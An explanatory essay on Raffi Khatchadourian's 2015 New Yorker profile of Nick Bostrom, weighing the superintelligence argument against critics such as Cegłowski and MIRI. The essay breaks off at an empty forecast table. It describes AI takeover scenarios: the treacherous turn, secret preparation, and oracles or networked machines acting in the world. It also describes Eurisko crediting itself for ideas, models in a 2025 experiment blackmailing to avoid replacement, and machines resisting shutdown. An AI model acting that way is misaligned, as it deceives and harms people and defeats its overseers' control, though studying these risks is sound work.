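# "The Doomsday Invention": Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker Profile of Nick Bostrom

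## The article, its subject and the moment it appeared

Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) is a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford who argued that machines more intelligent than people might cause human extinction. The New Yorker ran it in the issue of 23 November 2015, on pages 64 to 79, under "A Reporter at Large", its heading for long reported pieces. The subtitle is a question about whether artificial intelligence will bring utopia or destruction. The article was online by 16 November, when *Barbied Wire*, an item in the NextDraft newsletter, pointed readers to it.

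The article has three parts. "Omens" introduces Bostrom, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the Future of Humanity Institute, the small Oxford research group he directed, then recounts his youth and the ideas about extinction he developed in the 1990s. "The Machines" is mostly a history of AI research, starting with the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, but it also lays out the book's argument and the doubts of working researchers. In "Mission Control", Khatchadourian returns to the institute, covers the sudden technical progress of the early 2010s and follows Bostrom to a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. The article ends with a walk through St James's Park.

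A reader needs a few terms to follow the article. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that human-level AI might lead to superintelligence through an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines sets off rapid self-improvement. The control problem is how to make sure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. Part of the difficulty comes from instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any final goal.

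An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe that civilization recovered from would not count. The Great Filter is a step so improbable that it stops nearly all life from becoming a civilization visible across space. Bostrom worries that this step may still lie ahead of humanity. Deep learning, the technique behind the progress described in the third part, means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data.

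### Bostrom's path to Oxford

Khatchadourian presents Bostrom's early life as a late awakening. Bostrom, then Niklas Boström, grew up as an only child in Helsingborg, on the south coast of Sweden, and hated school. In 1989 he found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing, and decided that he had wasted his life so far. He did his final school year from home and completed the exams in ten weeks. As a graduate student in Stockholm, he studied the philosopher W. V. Quine and then took up theoretical physics.

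In 1996, while at the London School of Economics, Bostrom joined the online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation. The Extropians were a libertarian branch of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. They wanted superintelligent machines as a means to that end, and were already discussing much of what Bostrom later organised in his book. According to the article, he co-founded the more academic World Transhumanist Association a year later. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on Bostrom, dates the founding to 1998.

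The article then goes almost straight to Oxford. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* fills the gap with a doctorate finished in 2000, two years of lecturing at Yale, and a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford from 2003. His dissertation was about the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. The article remarks that the dissertation baffled his advisers, but the *Curriculum Vitae* also records that Robert Nozick, one of the best-known American philosophers of the time, selected it for a series of outstanding dissertations. On his website, Bostrom calls the Doomsday Argument inconclusive, though readers of the profile might assume he accepts it.

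In January 2023 Bostrom made public, with an apology, an email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to publish it. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He repudiated the email in 2023 and, as Ough reports, said he had also apologised within a day of sending it. Khatchadourian's 2015 article, which portrays the list as eccentric and fertile, contains no sign that he knew of the email.

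### The institute in 2015

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist. It was planned to last three years but ran until 2024. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who was there almost from the start, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period. They mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. AI safety became a major focus only after 2009.

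According to Sandberg's figures, about 60 per cent of the institute's money up to 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford and 20 per cent from private donors. The remaining 20 per cent came from Amlin, a reinsurance company worried that the whole industry relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. The article leaves out the insurance work. Khatchadourian preferred stranger examples, such as a fellow's study of whether ordinary matter could turn into dark matter in a runaway process, and discussions of how best to organise a space empire. He also sat in on a more sober session about whether a continent-wide famine could set off events that ended in extinction.

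The article also makes the setting sound a little more attractive than it was. It places the institute on a winding street in a thousand-year-old part of Oxford, but according to Ough, the building itself, Littlegate House, was an ugly office block with too few windows.

### The book and its admirers

Sandberg writes that *Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a general book on existential risk, which Bostrom started in 2009, and that the chapter kept growing until it became the whole book. An early manuscript was circulating at a conference in Oxford by January 2011. Khatchadourian thought the book's contribution was to bring the discipline of analytic philosophy to a mess of ideas from the margins of academic life, and he did not think Bostrom was aiming for deep originality.

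The article's first sentence calls the book a "Times best-seller", and Bostrom uses much the same phrase in his CV. The book's recorded place is 17th on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014, a monthly specialist list separate from the weekly nonfiction lists that most readers will have in mind. People in publishing did treat a place on the science list as bestseller status. In May 2014 the literary agency Janklow & Nesbit (2014) announced that Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* had entered it, also at number 17. So the phrase is defensible, but it suggests a bigger popular success than 17th place on a science list can support.

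The people who endorsed Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, matter more than its sales. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it and said he could not understand people who saw no problem. Stephen Hawking echoed the warning, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, in Khatchadourian's words, received the book as "a work of importance". Supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. On his website, Bostrom quotes one of them, Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, who said the book may turn out to be the most important alarm since Carson's if it gets the reception it deserves.

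None of this is evidence about machines, and at least one of the admirers knew Bostrom. Ough describes how Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house in the institute's early days, with Bostrom in the master bedroom collecting the rent. A reader weighing Parfit's praise would want to know this, even though Parfit was quite capable of judging a book on its merits. Khatchadourian doesn't mention it, though he immediately adds that most of the people who saw no problem worked in AI themselves.

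### Late 2015

Popular writers had covered Bostrom before The New Yorker did. Ross Andersen wrote an essay about him and his colleagues for the online magazine Aeon. Wikipedia's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists it as "Omens", dated 25 February 2013, and the first part of Khatchadourian's article has the same title. The blog post *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* recommends Andersen's essay and highlights a passage on the danger of a machine that only answers questions, an example Khatchadourian also uses.

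In January 2015, Tim Urban published a long two-part explainer on the blog Wait But Why that drew heavily on Bostrom's book. The Observer followed in June 2016 with an interview by Tim Adams. Its headline was Bostrom's line about humans as small children playing with a bomb, which Khatchadourian had quoted in his second paragraph. Urban was explaining ideas and Adams was interviewing one man, while the New Yorker piece had the space to show Bostrom with researchers who did not share his views and to report what they said to him.

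Funding for AI safety research was also growing. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* counts nearly 300 applications for the grants and 37 winning teams, which shared about $7 million in the first round. Bostrom's institute received $1.8 million from the programme, by Sandberg's count. Less than two weeks after the article's cover date, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced a new research centre, based in Cambridge, with Bostrom's institute as one of the partners. Four days later, Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, advertised four postdoctoral posts at Bostrom's institute.

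The grants were in preparation before the article appeared, so the timing does not show that the article led to them. In *2015 in review*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian AI safety organisation, Malo (2016) attributed the growth in interest to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference. The profile reached general readers when that growth was well under way.

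### The portrait and the argument

Khatchadourian could watch Bostrom at first hand, but superintelligence itself was hard to report on because there was none to visit and Bostrom's reasons for fearing it are chains of conditional claims.

Khatchadourian uses scenes to introduce ideas. While waiting in a corridor for Bostrom, who arrives at two in the afternoon, he reads a plaque to Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of a nuclear strike in 1962. A reader can gather from the plaque that people here believe one obscure person might prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom then drinks his lunch to save time, filling an industrial blender with lettuce, carrots, cauliflower, blueberries, whey powder and other ingredients. Sandberg explains that Bostrom worries about anything that might be bad for his brain, so the lunch scene also introduces what Bostrom values most, which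 is minds.

At the Royal Society, Bostrom wears a leather band around his ankle. Its buckle carries contact details for Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona that will keep his body in liquid nitrogen after his death, in the hope that later technology can revive him or upload his mind to a computer. The article ends in St James's Park, where Khatchadourian recalls that the lawns were once a marsh and then a leper hospital. He imagines digital beings clearing them for computer banks a thousand years from now, and the park's history makes that span of time easier to grasp.

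The profile's facts hold up where other accounts cover them. Ough, working from his own interviews, also describes Bostrom's smoothie, with a slightly different recipe. The late hours come across as an eccentricity in the profile, but Ough writes that Bostrom worked at night partly to stay in touch with his wife and young son in Montreal. The profile mentions the night work and, some pages later, the family in Montreal, but doesn't connect them.

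The profile relies on Bostrom's interest in immortality more than on any other personal detail. Khatchadourian quotes Daniel Hill, a friend from graduate school, who traced Bostrom's interest in science to a wish to live forever. He also finds a longing for immortality throughout Bostrom's articles, which is an overstatement. The publication list in Bostrom's CV includes several pieces on life extension, such as "Who Wants to Live Forever?", but also papers on Quine, on puzzles in probability, and on why the cars in the next lane seem to go faster. Still, Bostrom himself has connected life extension to his concern with existential risk. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), a set of notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records him suggesting that if anti-ageing and cryonics research became more respectable, people might take long-term outcomes seriously, and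 existential risk might fall.

Bostrom's hope of having his mind uploaded gives him good reason to want superintelligence soon, and he told the Royal Society that it would be tragic never to develop machine intelligence fully. Taken alone, a wish to live forever is an argument for hurrying, so it does not explain why he wanted people to be careful.

Bostrom puts an enormous value on reducing existential risk because he counts the digital minds that might one day exist. In the article's example, given a one-per-cent chance of such a future, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth 10²⁰ present-day lives. (That figure requires about 10⁴² future minds. The article speaks of "trillions", but a trillion would yield only one ten-billionth of a life.) Anyone who gives no weight to uploaded minds can reject the calculation, and it is useful to know that Bostrom would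 like to become one. The argument about the danger from machines does not depend on this calculation. Whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off has nothing to do with Alcor, the cryonics company, and the people already alive are reason enough to care about the answer.

The profile's facts are fairer to Bostrom than the order in which it presents them. Within the first few paragraphs, the technologist Jaron Lanier dismisses the whole debate as religion, a way of coping with the human condition. Khatchadourian then recounts the forest clearing, the Extropians and Hill's remark, and leaves the book's argument until the second part. He never endorses Lanier's diagnosis, but a reader who stopped at the end of the first part, "Omens," would have a full theory of why Bostrom believes in the danger and little more than a comparison with gorillas to judge whether he is right.

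## How the article explains the danger of superintelligent machines

Khatchadourian never sets out Bostrom's argument in one place. He covers the stakes and the lack of any sign of alien life in the first part of the article and machines mostly in the second, so readers have to connect the two themselves. The argument is roughly as follows. Human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters enormously, and the past can't show how big the chance is. A superintelligence might arrive suddenly and do terrible things in pursuit of a harmless goal, and people might fail either to contain it or to word their instructions well enough.

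In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb attacking the version of the argument in Bostrom's book. The text, *Superintelligence* (2016), is on his website, Idle Words. He lists six premises: that thinking minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that minds far cleverer than ours are possible, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself and could do so repeatedly. Cegłowski leaves the first four mostly unchallenged. He objects to the last two and to an assumption about motives that he introduces afterwards. The argument needs that assumption because the six premises alone don't imply that the machine would be dangerous.

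The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Cegłowski point by point in January 2017, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. They disagree partly about whether believers in the danger resemble a cult, much as Jaron Lanier suggests in the New Yorker article. MIRI replied that anyone who judged by psychology alone would have bet against the Wright brothers.

### What is at stake

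Khatchadourian compares Bostrom's interest in extinction to an insurance agent's, but he reports a calculation unlike those used in insurance, in which a minute cut in the risk is worth 10²⁰ lives. The article's "trillions" of digital minds are far too few to produce that figure, even on a generous reading. If a trillion minds existed at a time, with a new trillion every century for ten billion years, there would be 10²⁰ lives in total, and the cut in risk would be worth a hundredth of one life.

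The figure of 10²⁰ came from Bostrom, but he miscalculated it. In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", he put the number of possible future lives at 10⁵². Multiplying that by the 1 per cent chance (10⁻²) and the cut in risk (10⁻²⁰) gives 10³⁰, so his answer is too small by a factor of ten billion. A reader tried to redo the calculation in an online forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and couldn't make sense of it. The error doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusion, since 10²⁰ lives would already outweigh anything else a person could do.

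The same paper also has a more conservative estimate, which assumes no digital minds or space travel and is harder to dismiss than the more spectacular one Khatchadourian chose. It assumes 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes this estimate at the start of a series arguing that such figures are too high.

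Cegłowski objects to multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. He compares this reasoning to communism, under which people had to put up with shortages because fixing the world came first. MIRI replied that some periods in history have been pivotal, which is true but doesn't justify the calculation, because nobody can tell whether an action lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount.

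A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, contains a subtler objection. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and v is the value of one century. Then removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r, and removing all of it is worth v/r. (The formula fits a future in which each century is worth v more than the last.) At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the most anyone could gain is five times the value of a single century. That is a lot, but far from astronomical, because people who survive this century will probably die out in one of the next few. A defender of Bostrom's calculation can reply that the risk will fall close to zero once humanity is through the dangerous period. Khatchadourian doesn't tell readers that the calculation depends on this.

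### Why the past is no guide

Extinction can only happen once, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. Bostrom thinks the most worrying dangers are the new ones, since it would have been hard to wipe out humanity with seventeenth-century technology. Khatchadourian gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A later study dismissed the idea. Cegłowski opens his talk with the same episode and points out that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks the study of minds is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions of doom, but also to distrust reassurance, because no one can rule out a catastrophe from superintelligence by calculation, as physicists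 did for the atomic bomb.

Bostrom also looks for evidence in the sky. The galaxy has some ten billion Earth-like planets, many of them far older than ours. The article's example, Kepler 452b, may be one and a half billion years older. Bostrom estimates that probes moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light could colonise the whole Milky Way in twenty million years, so a civilisation with that head start could have done it dozens of times. Yet astronomers have found no sign of one. Perhaps such probes are impossible, or most aliens prefer to stay at home, but people would notice even a few expanding civilisations. Bostrom concludes that something, known as the Great Filter, nearly always stops life from getting that far.

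If the improbable step was the origin of life, or the arrival of DNA, humanity is already past it. Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars is lifeless. Microbes there would suggest that life starts easily, making it more likely that the improbable step comes later, perhaps still ahead of humanity. A fossil with a backbone would be worse, because it would rule out many more early steps as the improbable one. This reasoning assumes that life on Mars began independently, since microbes carried between the planets on a meteorite would not be evidence of how often life starts.

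The first part of the article closes with Bostrom's suggestion that the filter might be a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and hardly any survives. Artificial intelligence is a poor candidate for that technology, though readers will naturally think of it because the next heading is "The Machines". By Bostrom's own reasoning about instrumental goals, a machine that destroyed its makers would go on gathering resources and spread through the galaxy at least as visibly as they would have. A machine might destroy its makers and then stop, but an empty sky is still a better reason to worry about engineered diseases, for example, than about superintelligence.

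### How it could arrive suddenly

Khatchadourian starts quoting I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion partway through. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also includes the preceding sentences, in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity, and adds the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. So such a machine could design a better one. But that isn't enough for an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good's argument requires the gains to hold up from one round to the next, and in this passage he just says that they "unquestionably" would.

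Khatchadourian gives fair attention to doubts that came up when AI researchers met at Asilomar, in California: whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether better software could replace learning from experience, and whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking. He adds that, as of 2015, no programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself.

Cegłowski has the same worry. He points out that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best surgeon who ever lived. He thinks artificial minds may be just as tangled, and that they too would need a long childhood. MIRI replied that this is an obvious difference between computers and people. A program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. It can also pool experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for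 twenty years will see about 100,000, and by MIRI's estimate Britain's National Health Service deals with that many people in under four hours. The article doesn't mention the speed of electronics, Cegłowski's fifth premise, so its readers miss one of the better reasons to expect rapid change.

They also miss some evidence from Eurisko, a program the article describes for another purpose. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted it to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for discovering rules. His journal paper *EURISKO* (1983) says he had hoped the program would usefully modify the code that controlled it, but that this "has always resulted in bugs". *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it made some other parts of itself more efficient. So a program could improve itself in a small way in the early 1980s, and this didn't lead to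 runaway improvement. This doesn't show what far more capable systems could do, but it would have given readers firmer evidence than a dispute over whether Good was justified in writing "unquestionably".

Bostrom also describes how superintelligence could arrive suddenly without a machine improving itself. Researchers might work for decades to build a machine as intelligent as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. Because the brains of the village idiot and the genius are almost identical, the step from one to the other might be trivial, and nobody would have seen cause for alarm until it was too late.

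This assumes that machines move up the same scale of intelligence as animals, and the article gives a counterexample. I.B.M.'s chess program beat Garry Kasparov but couldn't have beaten a three-year-old at noughts and crosses. A machine can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another, so it is hard to say when it has reached the level of the village idiot. Uneven ability doesn't remove the danger of surprise, though, because a machine would need to be outstanding only at designing machines to start Good's loop.

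### Harmless goals and harmful means

Khatchadourian introduces instrumental goals with the example of Eurisko. In his version, Lenat's program was built to teach itself a naval role-playing game. After ten thousand matches, it found the "morally grotesque" strategy of fielding thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament, and they insisted on changing the rules. The next year it won again by making its damaged ships sink themselves.

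Lenat's paper contradicts much of this. The game was Traveller, a futuristic war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Lenat also tried Eurisko on mathematics and microchip design. Its winning fleet of 1981 had 96 ships, because the rules allowed at most 100, and most of them were slow and heavily armoured. The phrase "cannon fodder" is partly accurate, since Eurisko relied on numbers and typically lost about fifty ships while destroying all of the enemy's twenty. But the main fleet of 1982 was fast and had no armour. Neither Lenat nor Johnson mentions ships that sank themselves.

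Khatchadourian's story is closer to one Malcolm Gladwell told in The New Yorker in May 2009. In a passage quoted by the blogger Peter (2009), Lenat remembers ships with "absolutely no defense and no mobility". So the change may have come from Lenat's own memory almost thirty years later.

Lenat also helped the program win. Each morning he went through its results, threw out rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40, and said that neither could have won without the other. A contributor to an online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, suspects that even 40 per cent is too much, because Lenat had software to promote. That is a guess about his motives, but even by Lenat's own estimate, Eurisko relied more on human help than the article suggests.

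Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on them. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought the program found such tricks partly because it had no common sense about what a fleet should look like.

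This is a good example of a machine reaching its goal in a way nobody had in mind. It doesn't show an instrumental goal, because Eurisko never acted to get more computers or to stop Lenat from switching it off. Khatchadourian leaves out a more worrying story that Johnson tells. Lenat once noticed that Eurisko kept raising the value of one of its new rules. The rule did nothing useful. It found the ideas with the highest ratings and entered its own name as their creator.

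Khatchadourian introduces instrumental goals by asking what would happen if Eurisko were superintelligent and connected to the Internet. It might gather resources, invent technology or take steps to avoid being turned off, and it might care about people no more than people care about ants. He doesn't explain why, but MIRI argues that a machine will usually get more of what it is trying to achieve if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

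Cegłowski replies that intelligence doesn't have to come with ambition. His example is an old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft. MIRI partly agrees and hopes that engineers can build machines with limited aims. It doubts that this will happen by itself, because it's easier to specify "as much as possible" than "enough", and because companies can make money from machines that do more.

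There is now some experimental evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers a job in a simulated company and let them find out that someone planned to replace them. Models from every developer resorted at least sometimes to harmful acts such as blackmail. The experiment shows that a model can adopt the goal of avoiding replacement without being told to. It can't show how often such acts would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had left the models few other options.

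One way to avoid these dangers might be to build an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that this might not be safer, because there could be "agent-like processes" inside it. In the article's example, borrowed from the film *Back to the Future*, the machine is asked whether you can turn a DeLorean into a time machine and travel to 1955. It needs to test its hypotheses, so it uses a police computer to impound a DeLorean that happens to be near a clock tower. The example is silly, but it shows how a machine built only to answer questions could still act in the world to find an answer.

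The weak spot is the police computer, which a sensible designer would not connect to an oracle. Cegłowski similarly argues that Stephen Hawking, however clever, couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, and that a program on a server can't physically move things either. MIRI answered that a program with an Internet connection could hire someone to move the cat, and that people are easier to persuade than cats because they act on reasons. An oracle without a connection could still try to persuade the people who question it, so disconnecting it would reduce the danger but not remove it.

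### Genies and owls

Bostrom finds it hard to believe that people could stop a superintelligent machine at the last minute, as film characters usually do with machines like HAL 9000 in *2001*. Khatchadourian is openly sceptical here and complains that Bostrom often gives machines almost divine powers, such as working out the nature of the universe and of human society by inspecting their own code. The complaint is fair, but the case against relying on containment doesn't depend on these powers, because people connect computers to the Internet to make them more useful.

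If nobody can contain the machine, a lot depends on what people ask it to do. Bostrom compares it to the genies of fairy tales, who grant wishes that turn out to be curses because the master asked for the wrong thing. The book's opening fable is about a different failure, in which the helper has appetites of its own. Some sparrows want an owl to protect and advise them, and they put off learning how to tame one until they have found an egg.

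In Bostrom's book, a few sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame owls, and they find it very difficult with no owl to practise on. Khatchadourian leaves these sparrows out, and with them Bostrom's admission that early safety research may not get far. MIRI argues for starting early anyway, because people would lose little if the problem turned out to be easy, compared with the great deal they would lose by starting late on a hard one.

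Others think the task is hopeless. Cegłowski points out that programmers can't even make a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to write down human ethics without a mistake. An audience member at the Royal Society made a similar point to Bostrom about computer worms. Bostrom replied that people who think the problem is hopeless and people who think it will solve itself both conclude there is no need to make an effort. MIRI's more practical answer to Cegłowski is that engineers should aim for machines that do limited tasks and let people correct them, since nobody will get ethics right the first time.

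### What the article leaves out of the book

The genie comparison raises the question of why such a clever machine would not understand what people meant. Bostrom's answer is that a superintelligence could understand what people wanted and not care. This follows from his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Khatchadourian never mentions the thesis. He reports only that Bostrom expects machines to be "rigidly fixated" on their goals, and so offers readers no argument against the belief that wisdom brings kindness.

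Cegłowski disputes the thesis, as he suspects that complex minds have complex motives. MIRI's counterexample is a company, which can have an elaborate organisation and still pursue only profit. This shows that a complex mind can have a simple motive, but how likely that is depends on how people build the machine.

The article also leaves out the best-known illustration of the thesis, the paper-clip maximizer. This machine's only goal is to make paper clips, and it turns everything, including people, into more of them. Cegłowski thinks it would spend its time writing poems about paper clips. The example is so easy to mock that readers lose little without it.

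The article's omission of the treacherous turn is more serious. Bostrom uses this term for a machine that behaves well while it is weak, because doing so serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough to achieve them despite opposition. Someone who has read only the article might think that careful testing would expose a dangerous machine. The village-idiot passage explains why progress might be too fast for anyone to become alarmed, which is a separate problem from a machine hiding its goals.

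The article also doesn't explain why one bad machine would be decisive when there might be many others to keep it in check. The book's explanation is that one project or machine could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could take control of the world. *Machine Smart*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the result a "singleton", a single power in charge of humanity's future. The review overstates Bostrom's position when it says he expects the machine to improve itself within seconds, hours or days. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he only argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is more probable than a slow one, and by "moderate" he means months or years.

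Cegłowski doubts that any single mind could get so far ahead, because human power depends on a whole civilisation. The best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. MIRI replied that a machine needn't be alone, since it could copy itself onto every server it had and share what each copy learned. The copies would still need factories, and therefore people's help at first.

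The book describes how a machine might get past that stage in four phases: researchers build a first version, it improves itself, it prepares in secret, and then it acts openly. Cegłowski quotes the end, in which tiny factories all over the world start producing nerve gas or mosquito-sized missiles. Khatchadourian understandably preferred the DeLorean, but his article has no counterpart to the secret preparation. That phase matters more than the nerve gas, because the machine still depends on people then and they might catch it.

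## The researchers it quotes and how their forecasts have fared

Most of the sceptics in the article say that it is too early to bother with Bostrom's argument, and few say that it is wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher, whom the article doesn't name, was no more worried about the danger than about overpopulation on Mars.

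Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, dismissed the fear as a "Frankenstein complex" but agreed that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. Decades earlier he had written a short paper about them, then decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time scales. In an interview with Inverse, he called the worry reasonable in a "50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame".

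This is a respectable reason for waiting, because if the machine is a century away, researchers can know little about how it will work and may waste their effort. Bostrom replies that solving the control problem may take longer than building AI, so a late arrival is not very reassuring.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook and is one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in the field, answers the sceptics with a story about physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had helped to show how much energy atoms contain, said that anyone who hoped to use it was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford threw him out when he came to discuss it, and Einstein was sceptical too. About a decade later, scientists used Szilard's idea to build the atomic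 bomb.

The story shows that the greatest expert in a field can be wrong about what is impossible, and that a missing idea can turn up overnight. But Russell picked it because the expert was wrong, and the article also has examples of the opposite mistake, such as the Dartmouth researchers of 1955, who hoped for a significant advance in one summer. The idea also came much faster than the bomb, which took another twelve years and an enormous industrial effort. And the bomb went off when people wanted it to, so the analogy is no help in judging whether a machine would obey.

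Russell's concern about AI did not depend on its being close. In 2016, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom, in his book, explicitly declines to predict an imminent breakthrough.

### Religion, distraction and despair

Jaron Lanier's objection that the debate is really about religion concerns the people who hold the belief. It may fit some of the Extropians, but it fits Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, much less well. Dafoe and Russell credit Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Khatchadourian writes that people who see no problem tend to work in AI, which readers could easily take to mean that people in AI tend to see no problem. Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists prominent researchers who had made strong statements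 about extreme risk or an early singularity. The list doesn't measure how common the view was, but it shows that the worry was not confined to outsiders.

Lanier has remained a sceptic. Pangambam S (2026) published a transcript in *StarTalk* in May of Lanier's episode of Neil deGrasse Tyson's talk show, called "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)". The title is a claim about the technology, so evidence can bear on it in a way it can't on a diagnosis of other people's motives. Even if AI is made entirely out of human work, it might still do something that none of the people who did that work wanted.

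Other researchers thought Bostrom was distracting people from privacy, unemployment, weapons and dangerous driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked about this more practical kind of ethics, Bostrom was dismayed and said he feared it would displace concern for the longer term. He then conceded that building bridges might be useful. The two sides were competing for attention and money, so each could accept that the other's problem was real.

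In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the practical researchers a better argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. It rejects the view that AI is like a separate species and cites Bostrom as an example of that view.

The man at the Royal Society who brought up computer worms agreed with Bostrom more than he seemed to. He expected AI to be highly adaptive and spread across many machines, and thought people would work with it, or for it, without necessarily containing it. So he accepted the loss of control that Bostrom was warning about, and only doubted that anyone could prevent it.

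### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

Khatchadourian uses two meetings to show how researchers' views changed. In 2007 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as president. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, who called many of his own thoughts "partly baked ideas". It amused Horvitz that outsiders now studied one of them like the Bible, but he wanted to know whether researchers could do anything in advance about a bad outcome.

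In 2009 he brought researchers together at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research. One group studied short-term problems, such as criminals using AI. David McAllester led the group on long-term problems, which said that nobody could evaluate the danger without more technical work and that near-term concerns should come first for now. Some panellists suspected that transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency. Bart Selman of Cornell, a co-organiser, remembered the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". McAllester was less sure, and was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years.

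Then deep learning started to work. The method was decades old, but from 2010 researchers had far more data and cheap, powerful processors made for video games. Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising photographs, compared with about 5 per cent for people. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought soon afterwards, built a system that played seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all previous programs at six and was better than people at three. Russell, impressed by a video of a four-legged robot that kept its balance when kicked, told Khatchadourian, "Locomotion: done." That was premature. Near the start of the same article, Khatchadourian writes that AI could barely guide robots to open doors.

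In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark hosted the meeting in Puerto Rico. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights. The meeting ended with an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial".

The contrast is somewhat overstated. Some of the change in mood must have come from the guest list, since Horvitz had gathered AI researchers, while Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute exists to reduce existential risk, also invited legal scholars and people who already worked on AI safety. A researcher could also sign the letter without expecting superintelligence. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon offers better evidence of a real shift. He told Khatchadourian that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were gaping holes in the field's knowledge, and that he no longer felt that way. He still couldn't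 say whether intelligence needed a million special tricks or about twenty-three general mechanisms.

### The forecasts in December 2026

| Source | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
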